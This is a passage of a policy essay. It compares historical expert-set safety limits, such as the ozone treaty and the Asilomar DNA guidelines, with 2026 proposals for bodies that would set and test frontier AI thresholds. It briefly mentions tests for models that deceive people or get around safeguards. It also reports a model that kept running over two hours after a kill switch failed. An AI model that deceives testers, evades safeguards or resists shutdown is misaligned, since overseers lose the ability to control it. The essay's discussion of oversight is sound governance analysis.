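| Food additives, 1950s | Partly* | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly* | Yes | Probably* |
| Nuclear equipment, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly* | Yes | Probably* |
| Genetic engineering, 1976 | No | Partly* | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly* | Yes | Unknown |
| CFCs, 1987 | Partly* | Yes | Makers only | Partly* | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
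| Methyl bromide, 1990s | Partly* | Yes | Makers only | Partly* | Yes | Late | Yes | Yes, late* |
| Whale catches, 1993 | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | No | Not in use | – | – | Unclear* |
| Beef hormones, 1995 | Mostly* | Yes | No | Split | Narrowly | Not in the EU | No | Unclear* |
| Flu papers, 2011 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The entries in the column for settled science are mostly judgements. The radiation experts of 1934 are marked "partly" because they understood burns but not cancer, and someone who thinks cancer was the real hazard would write "no". The last column is even less certain. CFCs are its best-supported entry, because scientists have measured the fall in chlorine in the upper atmosphere.

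There are good reasons not to infer the conditions for successful delegation directly from a table like this. Taken at face value, it suggests that science matters less than people think, because governments did not use the whaling scientists' unusually well-tested procedure but followed the genetic engineers' advice when there was almost no evidence about the hazard.

### Famous cases and small numbers

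People looking for lessons study committees they have heard of, and most of those lasted. Suppose 100 committees start work, 80 with settled science and 20 without, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. A historian who studies only the ten successes will find that eight had settled science. Settled science will look like a condition of success even though it made no difference.

A survey that includes the nuclear trigger list but omits the failed Baruch Plan makes international nuclear control look easier to achieve than it was. In that plan, the United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan. One of them concludes that Moscow saw it as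 a way to make American dominance permanent. According to the same work, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The committee that wrote the trigger list therefore began with an agreement that had taken more than 20 years to reach.

The table's ten cases are also too few to include every combination of the four conditions, because four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in $2^4 = 16$ ways. The conditions also tend to occur together, since governments are more willing to act on a hazard that scientists understand.

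The list may also leave out an important condition. CFCs and methyl bromide have identical entries for all four conditions, but only the CFC producers had substitutes to sell, which probably explains why the CFC phase-out went much faster.

Timing is a more serious problem, because observers usually fill in a table like this after the committee has done its work, when the science looks settled and the industry looks cooperative. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, complained that frustration over climate talks had led "revisionists" to relabel the treaty as an easy victory (Benedick 1999). He had an obvious interest in making the treaty seem difficult, but the dates mostly support his account.

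### The ozone treaty came before the proof

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 |
| March 1988 | An international panel of scientists attributes the hole to CFCs |
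| 1990 | Governments agree to phase out CFCs completely |
| 1990–1994 | Chemical companies start large-scale production of HFC-134a, and carmakers switch their air-conditioning to it |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol six months before scientists settled the cause of the ozone hole. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes this as precaution, since governments acted while cause and effect were still uncertain. They had a plausible theory and 13 years of research. But the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* recounts that DuPont could still tell Congress in 1987 that the science was not conclusive.

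Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that even in the 1988 report, the panel agreed that ozone was declining around the world but did not agree on why. This is compatible with the date in the table, because the panel was more confident about the cause of the Antarctic hole than about the cause of the smaller losses elsewhere. Grundmann uses the timing to argue against the popular story that scientists were unanimous and governments obeyed them.

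He offers a less flattering explanation for American support. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, and its manufacturers complained that European rivals had gained an unfair advantage. A treaty would put the same limits on everyone. Luck also helped. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) retells Benedick's account, in which the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents in his own administration. Britain, the most prominent European opponent, had just handed over the presidency of the European Community. The US Senate then ratified the treaty unanimously, as Benedick (2005) told senators, but that vote alone would wrongly suggest that the government had been willing all along.

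Historians disagree more about the substitutes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made it easier to agree on. If so, the treaty mostly formalized what companies were already about to do.

Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 chemicals that experts considered the best replacements for CFCs. Few appeared before 1987, and their number was not rising. She compared the 14 with other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to that group, patents on CFC substitutes rose by about 400 per cent after the treaty and articles by about 500 per cent. A different statistical method gave smaller rises of about 135 and 180 per cent.

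Patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable, they should have rushed to file patents in late 1987. Patents also rose about as much for chemicals that don't go into consumer products, which suggests that consumer demand didn't cause the increase.

Her evidence is strong against the idea that finished substitutes were already available, but weaker on whether the treaty alone led companies to develop them. Scientists explained the ozone hole only six months after governments signed the treaty, and their explanation could have led companies to expect much stricter limits. Yearly patent counts can hardly separate the effects of these two events.

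Each side is right about some uses of CFCs. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed, factories could save a lot of CFCs through recycling, and one substitute, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. For refrigerators and air-conditioners, chemists had known the likely replacement molecules for decades, but nobody had worked out how to make most of them cheaply, whether they were toxic, or how to redesign the equipment. Manufacturers had dropped this research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no sign of a law that would make anyone buy them.

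Dugoua concludes that the treaty worked in stages. Governments first agreed on a cut that companies expected to manage, and trade restrictions made it binding. Companies then had to invest in research, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut, so governments could agree on further cuts in 1990 and 1992. Falkner (2005) similarly calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that later developments transformed. A measurable endpoint and a credible threat existed at the start, but the substitutes and much of the political support came later.

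### Genetic engineers who went first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had evidence either way. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest kinds of work.

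About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They could not estimate the danger, so they agreed that the more hazardous an experiment seemed, the stronger the barriers around it should be. The barriers could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought that a few kinds of experiment should not be done yet.

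The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million preserve the foreign DNA under conditions meant to resemble the outside world. No suitable bacteria existed at the time of the Asilomar meeting, so Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama had to breed a strain that died without special nutrients. The biologists therefore created both an endpoint and the means of meeting it while still knowing almost nothing about the harm.

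A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, even though the guidelines weren't law. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. There were too many laboratories for NIH to inspect them all closely, but the threat of losing funding made up for this because nearly all of them depended on NIH money.

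In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes a researcher accidentally added. NIH scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

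Asilomar is a good example of experts setting limits first and learning afterwards, but revising those limits was easy because it meant loosening them, which nobody affected minded. The radiation and ozone experts had to tighten their limits, which costs somebody money. Nobody can say how much harm the Asilomar guidelines prevented, either, since the original hazard turned out to be small.

The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force the month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had joined it but secretly used genetic engineering to try to make deadlier germs, and a rule that scientists followed to keep their grants had no effect on that programme.

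The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering did not bind private companies. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, opened two months before NIH published them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, some of which would have covered industry, but none passed. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, and in 1980 NIH gave them a way to register their work. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It could do this quickly because experts had already written the rules.

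### Three accounts of how experts move governments

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known explanation of expert influence in 1992. He called a network of experts an "epistemic community" if they agree on what causes a problem, what would make people better off, and what policy to pursue. As *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* summarises his account, when governments are uncertain they most want such experts, who then help them work out their own interests. Haas later wrote about "usable knowledge", meaning accurate knowledge that officials can act on. He thought scientists were most influential if they reached agreement at some distance from politics before taking it to governments.

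Edward Parson, who studied the ozone panels for Issues in Science and Technology, argues that they succeeded where the 1979 studies had failed mainly because governments had by then agreed to the first cuts. He adds that people who assess technology can change what they are assessing far more than people who assess the atmosphere can. The engineers on the panels solved problems as they went and then taught their methods to others in their industries, so actual cuts stayed ahead of the legal limits.

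Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), think neither the conditions nor the expert body has to come first. They argue that people act on expert information only if it is relevant to their decisions, scientifically believable and produced by a fair process, each to at least a minimum degree. Which of the three matters most can change over time, and efforts to improve one can damage another. For example, inviting officials to choose the questions makes the answers more relevant but can make them look politically biased.

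In Nebraska, farmers and water managers asked government and university scientists what would happen to a shrinking aquifer if the district capped pumping. The scientists built a model with local data, and the two groups have kept up this exchange since the 1970s. By the late 1990s, managers of several Texas water districts were also ready to regulate, but they had few links to scientists and couldn't show farmers that limits would help. They got stuck without believable evidence, as the whaling scientists did when governments were unwilling to act.

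Haas and Parson disagree less than they seem to, because they explain different decisions. Haas's sequence fits the first modest step, for which governments needed atmospheric scientists to persuade them that CFCs were worth limiting. The scientists did not have to agree completely in 1987. Parson's sequence fits what followed, when governments needed engineers to find out how far the limits could go.

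### What has to come first

The order of events within each case is better evidence than the number of conditions it met, though it comes from only a few cases. It suggests that experts can start without settled science if they can identify a plausible harm and agree on which direction is safer, such as less radiation, fewer CFCs or stronger containment. The experts who voted on the flu papers lacked this agreement, which is one reason their votes never became a general rule.

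They also need someone who controls the conduct being limited and is willing to apply the limit. This doesn't have to be every government, or even one. Radiologists set the 1934 limit for their own profession, and a funding agency enforced the genetic engineering guidelines. Nobody in the whaling commission could make members use a procedure they didn't want, and better science would not have changed that.

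Experts can create many of the other conditions themselves. They need something to measure at the start, but it can be crude. Radiologists gauged dose by reddened skin before they adopted the roentgen, and biologists bred the bacteria that their own rules required. Committees can also narrow the estimate of the harm and win over doubtful governments by showing that limits are affordable.

Some conditions can make up for the absence of others. Control over money or markets can compensate for having many people to regulate, as NIH's grants did. Containment can compensate for not knowing how dangerous something is, because it works against several possible harms at once. A small number of suppliers reduces how many governments must agree. But whoever has the power to enforce the limit must still be willing to do so.

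### The case for waiting

In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues take the opposite view of AI. They argue that scientists have not agreed on what AI is or what effects it can have, and that policies made without that agreement risk being "torn down and rebuilt". They propose that a panel establish the science and leave regulation to others. One of their models is the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which has assessed the evidence since 1955 without setting limits. But experts had set the first international radiation limit in 1934, so the committee was improving a system of limits that already existed.

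Starting early still carries a risk, because a bad measure can become hard to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around it. The American unit for computer exports and the workplace limits copied from a 1968 list both lasted long after experts criticised them.

Early experts can also be wrong in public, as the 1979 studies were when they underestimated how far CFC use could fall. Mistakes that make rules too strict also do harm. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter on genetic engineering, came to regret it and thought the rules had wasted scientists' time on an imaginary danger. If a committee raises several false alarms, people may ignore its warning about a real danger.

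These are strong arguments against an early limit that is precise, permanent and hard to correct. They are weaker against a provisional limit, because companies will set their own limits while the experts wait, and those can become entrenched too. The ozone treaty reduced the damage that an early mistake could do. Companies thought they could manage its first cut, and governments had to review the cuts by 1990, eight years before the full 50 per cent cut was due.

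## How do the proposed bodies for setting AI thresholds measure up?

Even a provisional limit on AI needs someone to set it, test models against it and change it when it proves wrong. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI", in which experts would try to build international agreement about what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. It left standard-setting to a separate organisation. Most of the 2026 proposals go further by having experts write tests or standards, and several would let someone block a model that fails.

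The proposals differ in how they divide the three tasks involved in setting a safety limit. Most specify who will do the testing but are vague about who will decide how much risk to accept.

### A standards body funded by AI companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American body that would test frontier models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay most of the costs, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive. He wants independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, to hold most of the board seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

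The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

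Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would eventually have its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

This is a good plan for measuring abilities and keeping the tests up to date. But Hassabis does not say how much risk a model can pose and still pass. The board that sets the pass mark would decide that, and it would depend on industry money.

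FINRA also depends on industry money, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so they can't withhold funding or leave when they dislike a decision. FINRA can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

The AI version has since become a private effort. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards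 body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and run it without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, though TNW had not independently verified this. They do not seem to have launched it by early December.

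The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. 李 reports that its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already runs some. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. Their list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Such advisers could write excellent tests but would have no power to make a company accept a bad result.

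Competition law is another obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The engineers on the ozone panels had antitrust protection, but they were helping to carry out cuts that governments had already agreed. An exemption for applying the government's standards would be easier to defend than one for writing private standards.

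### A federal agency and a judge

Amodei wants the government to hold more of the power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that AI is moving very fast while politics barely moves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he proposed mandatory testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

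In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for specified catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act. The rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

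The FAA has legal powers that AI evaluators lack, but it still relies on the industry's expertise and lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would probably find it even harder to hire enough people who understood what they were approving.

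Review by an agency with too few staff can also become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but give it no power to block one. Under the framework, developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute added that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluation might be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

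By October Anthropic was lobbying for a draft bill based on its framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

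The FAA requires an aircraft manufacturer to show that its design is safe before the aircraft can fly, whereas Anthropic's draft bill requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are for AI, the FAA's approach would hold the model back, while Anthropic's would usually let it go ahead.

Review by a judge would still be an improvement on the export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June, which no court reviewed in advance. But the Commerce Department issued that order too, and unless Congress also restricted the department's use of export controls, it could use them again whenever it expected to lose in court.

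On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and companies would have to assess risks before training models, using them internally or releasing them. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

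Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, a fraction of the period Amodei wants the law to require. Tam explains in *United States* that Congress had several frontier AI bills pending in late November, including some that would require audits or let officials suspend a model, but had passed none of them.

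### California's licensed auditors

California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations he had commissioned from four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The experts want the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing during training and development as well as at release, according to Random Lengths News.

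The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. The experts also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, as the Gujarat pollution experiment did. The White House accord leaves that part out. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

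Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the current 15 days. They would also have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Requiring this demonstration would be worthwhile because, according to Fladgate, when one automated kill switch failed on 20 September, the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

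The experts would also let the state limit the use of AI to design AI and make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to it. These disclosures could give officials some of the evidence about automated research that only the companies now have.

Newsom has already signed laws that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. The baseline standards and the shutdown power need new legislation, which members can introduce from 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, says he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. So California has begun setting up a system of auditors before deciding exactly what they will check for. This order makes sense if the standards follow soon, but otherwise the auditors will mostly check companies against the companies' own promises.

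### Advisers and assessors

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked in October for an international body to oversee containment standards. It would apply one set of standards to the whole industry and publish a register of serious safety incidents, according to Infostart. The register might be as useful as the standards, because AI developers know most about their own incidents, whereas aviation investigators learn from accidents at every airline. The register could also supply some of the evidence needed to settle the dispute between Bengio and LeCun over containment. No government had agreed to create the body by early December.

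The European Union already has a scientific panel under the AI Act. The European Commission appoints its members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can advise on which models pose systemic risk and help develop ways to test them. The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can veto. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

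These powers mainly determine which models get closer attention. But the Commission could probably also ask the panel to write the expert thresholds it lacks, without waiting for a new law. This may be the quickest way for any government to get such thresholds.

The United Nations panel most closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues envisioned. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 on the secretary-general's recommendation, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals and report each year on what scientists know, but they can't tell governments what to do.

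| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Force | How often it changes | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided, but most of the board independent | Mostly AI companies | Voluntary, later compulsory | Perhaps quarterly | Overtaken by the companies' own plan |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The companies | Probably the companies | Unclear | Unclear | Planned |
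| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department registers evaluators | Companies may pay | A judge can stop a release | Congress would have to change the harm figures | Not law |
| California's plan | State licenses auditors | Mostly companies | Compulsory, with emergency shutdown | Unclear | Recommendations |
| Scientists' international body | Unclear | Unclear | Industry-wide standards | Unclear | Requested in an open letter |
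| EU scientific panel | European Commission | EU | Advice to a regulator with strong powers | By delegated amendment | In law |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | UN and donors | None | Yearly reports | At work |

### Which gaps would each one close?

The next table rates how much each design would help meet the conditions for setting limits if its backers carried it out as described. The ratings are judgements, and those for bodies that have only been proposed are generous.

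| Body | Science | Measurement | Independence from companies | Speed | Government backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Some | Good | Some | Good | Some |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Some | Some | Little | Good | Little |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Little | Some | Some | Some | Good |
| California's plan | Some | Some | Good | Some | Good, in one state |
| Scientists' international body | Some | Some | Good | Unclear | Little |
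| EU scientific panel | Some | Some | Good | Some | Good, in the EU |
| UN scientific panel | Good | Little | Good | Little | Little |

The designs that would revise tests fastest also rely most on companies, partly because companies can pay for staff and computing power immediately, while a government has to pass a budget. A compulsory levy would let a public body use the industry's money without asking for it each year.

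None of the designs deals well with foreign developers. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, and a rule for the American market would bind a Chinese company seeking American customers. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make other Chinese developers submit their models. The proposed board also has no seats for countries that use frontier AI but do not build it, although its decisions would determine which models they could buy.

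The Paris call for AI safety and security commits its signatories to common technical standards and some independent testing. But the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In October Hassabis said an international standards body would eventually be needed, with a certification process that could change quickly, The Indian Express reported in *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*.

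Open-weight models are even harder to restrict, because California could order a company to switch off its own servers, but this wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending could exempt a small company that gave away a very capable model, since giving it away earns little. The EU's rule is better here because the AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models. Even so, a restriction would have little effect unless the Commission imposed it before the model was published.

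Hassabis told Axios in July that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and nuclear weapons could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. If he is right, even a perfect test for the leading companies would mainly delay the danger. A threshold body should therefore also tell hospitals, software companies and health officials which abilities to prepare for and roughly when to expect them.

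### From 50 deaths to a laboratory test

Suppose a legislature wants to limit biological attacks. It defines the harm, experts turn that definition into tests and trigger levels, and a court or minister can overrule the experts.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one involving a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

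These figures specify how large the harm has to be, but not how likely. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. If the legislature does not choose a probability, the experts will have to. To use an invented number, the legislature could decide that AI may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.

The experts then need a threat model. Let $N$ be the number of groups that seriously attempt such an attack each year, and $p$ the small chance that any one of them succeeds without AI. If a model multiplies that chance by $u$, it adds about $N p (u - 1)$ to the yearly risk. Setting this equal to the permitted increase $R$ gives the highest uplift that the law allows:

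$$u = 1 + \frac{R}{Np}$$

With $R$ at one in 10,000 and $p$ at one in 100,000, the answer depends heavily on how many groups are trying.

| Serious attempts a year | Highest permitted uplift |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 times |
| 20 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 1.1 times |

Intelligence agencies might narrow the range, but nobody can count would-be attackers with much confidence. Three panels could therefore agree on how much risk to accept, reason correctly, and still set triggers of 1.1, 1.5 and 3. How cautious each panel is about something it can't measure depends as much on values as on science.

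Suppose they settle on 1.5 as the trigger. The best available test is a randomised laboratory trial. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 2025 models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62). The central estimate is below the trigger, but the top of the range is well above it. Experts who worry more about missing a dangerous model will go by the top of the range, while those who worry more about restricting a harmless one will go by the central estimate.

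They also have to estimate a model's effect on a whole attack from its effect on single tasks. If an attacker has to complete five tasks, and a model makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of $1.4^5$, or about 5.4, which is far above the trigger. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but people who manage one difficult task are often the ones who manage the next. Hong and colleagues also tested beginners, so someone has to decide whether the law is meant to protect against beginners or trained biologists.

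The statute itself contains some value judgements. An attack that kills 51 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million both count as catastrophic, so the law gives the experts no reason to be stricter about the pandemic. A legislature that shared the Dutch nuclear regulator's view could set a lower acceptable probability for each larger death toll. The statute's thresholds also equate $20 million of damage with one death or one serious injury. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

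For cyberattacks, the words "single incident" matter more than the law's $1 billion figure. Anterola and colleagues compared that figure with the damage from a whole year of attacks. The extra attacks in their ransomware example would cost $12 billion in total, but only about $4 million each. Criminals would also be directing the model, whereas the law's clause on cyberattacks covers those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Experts who followed the wording closely could conclude that a model that led to $12 billion of damage was not a catastrophic risk. The legislature should decide whether it wants that result.

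It did settle well the question of whether developers may discount dangerous information that is available elsewhere. They may if the information is already public, but not if the only other source is another AI model, so companies can't excuse their own models by pointing to their rivals'.

The last step is deciding who can overrule the experts, and on what grounds. Judges are good at checking whether the experts followed the statute, considered the evidence and treated companies alike. They are less equipped to decide whether 20 groups or 100 are trying to build a weapon, especially when the company's scientists contradict the government's. A minister has a better claim than a judge to decide that a model's benefits justify its risk, but should have to publish the reasons for overruling the experts, as British ministers do when they reject the recommended carbon budget.

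The law also has to specify whether the model stays on the market during the court case. Keeping it on sale lets a company gain from a long case, while withdrawing it lets the government do serious damage with a weak one. A short hold, perhaps 14 days, that expires unless a judge extends it would limit both problems.

### Should the same experts assess the evidence and set the rules?

Ho and colleagues kept their commission separate from the organisation that would set standards, and the UN panel follows the same principle. Defenders of this separation argue that scientists lose credibility once they start writing rules, because people who dislike a rule will attack the science behind it.

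Europe reorganised its food regulation partly for this reason. The British ministry that assured people beef was safe was also responsible for farmers' interests. In 1996 the government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. The EU later created EFSA to assess risks and left decisions to the Commission and the member states.

Separating the assessment of risks from the setting of limits is especially attractive for AI because rival governments may accept the same evidence even if they would never agree on rules. American and Chinese scientists could agree that a type of model helps people make viruses, while their governments chose different limits. Separation also means that a government can reject the advice without discarding the assessment.

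But in the laboratory example, only part of the experts' work can be separated from regulation. Experts can report a range from 0.74 to 2.62 without recommending anything, but to say whether the model passes, they need to know whether the rule refers to the centre of the range or the top. To design a useful trial, they also need to know whom the rule is meant to stop. An assessment written with no decision in mind may answer questions that no regulator needs answered.

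In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a committee of the US National Research Council advised agencies to keep their scientific findings distinct from their policy choices, but not to move their assessors into a separate organisation. The committee recognised that assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, which affect policy wherever the assessors work. A separate organisation would also lose touch with the people who used its work.

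This is the better approach for a national AI body. The experts could publish something like the table of attempts and uplifts, with a version for each level of risk the government might accept, and ministers could choose one in public. Everyone could then see which parts of the limit came from evidence, which from guesses and which from politics. A separate assessment body makes more sense internationally, where no one will let it write the rules.

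### Is a commission better than the alternatives?

Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much danger the public should face, and some think expert thresholds concede too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts also consider Amodei's plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. If the ban's supporters are right about the danger, a committee that adjusts threshold scores every quarter would be helping companies move towards a disaster.

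A ban would still need experts, because an inspector can't enforce "too powerful to control" without a test for it. The proposals in a memo by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would need them too. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Legislators can choose which harm to prevent and how cautious to be, but they are too slow to write the tests. Congress passed nothing in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

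The case for letting developers set the thresholds rests on their knowledge and on the cost of the alternatives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. Ferguson has a similar worry about moats. Developers have also shown some restraint voluntarily. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI shelved a planned release.

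Sacks is right about the burden of applying such rules to everyone, but Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Anthropic would exempt companies below its thresholds. Restraint is also least reliable when a company is about to fall behind. InfoCom reports that Amodei argues a single company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

Companies may also satisfy a rule without following its spirit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write the requirement in a way that a determined company can't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. His concern is a good argument against letting developers write both the test and the report, but a weaker one against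 using outside testers who choose their own questions.

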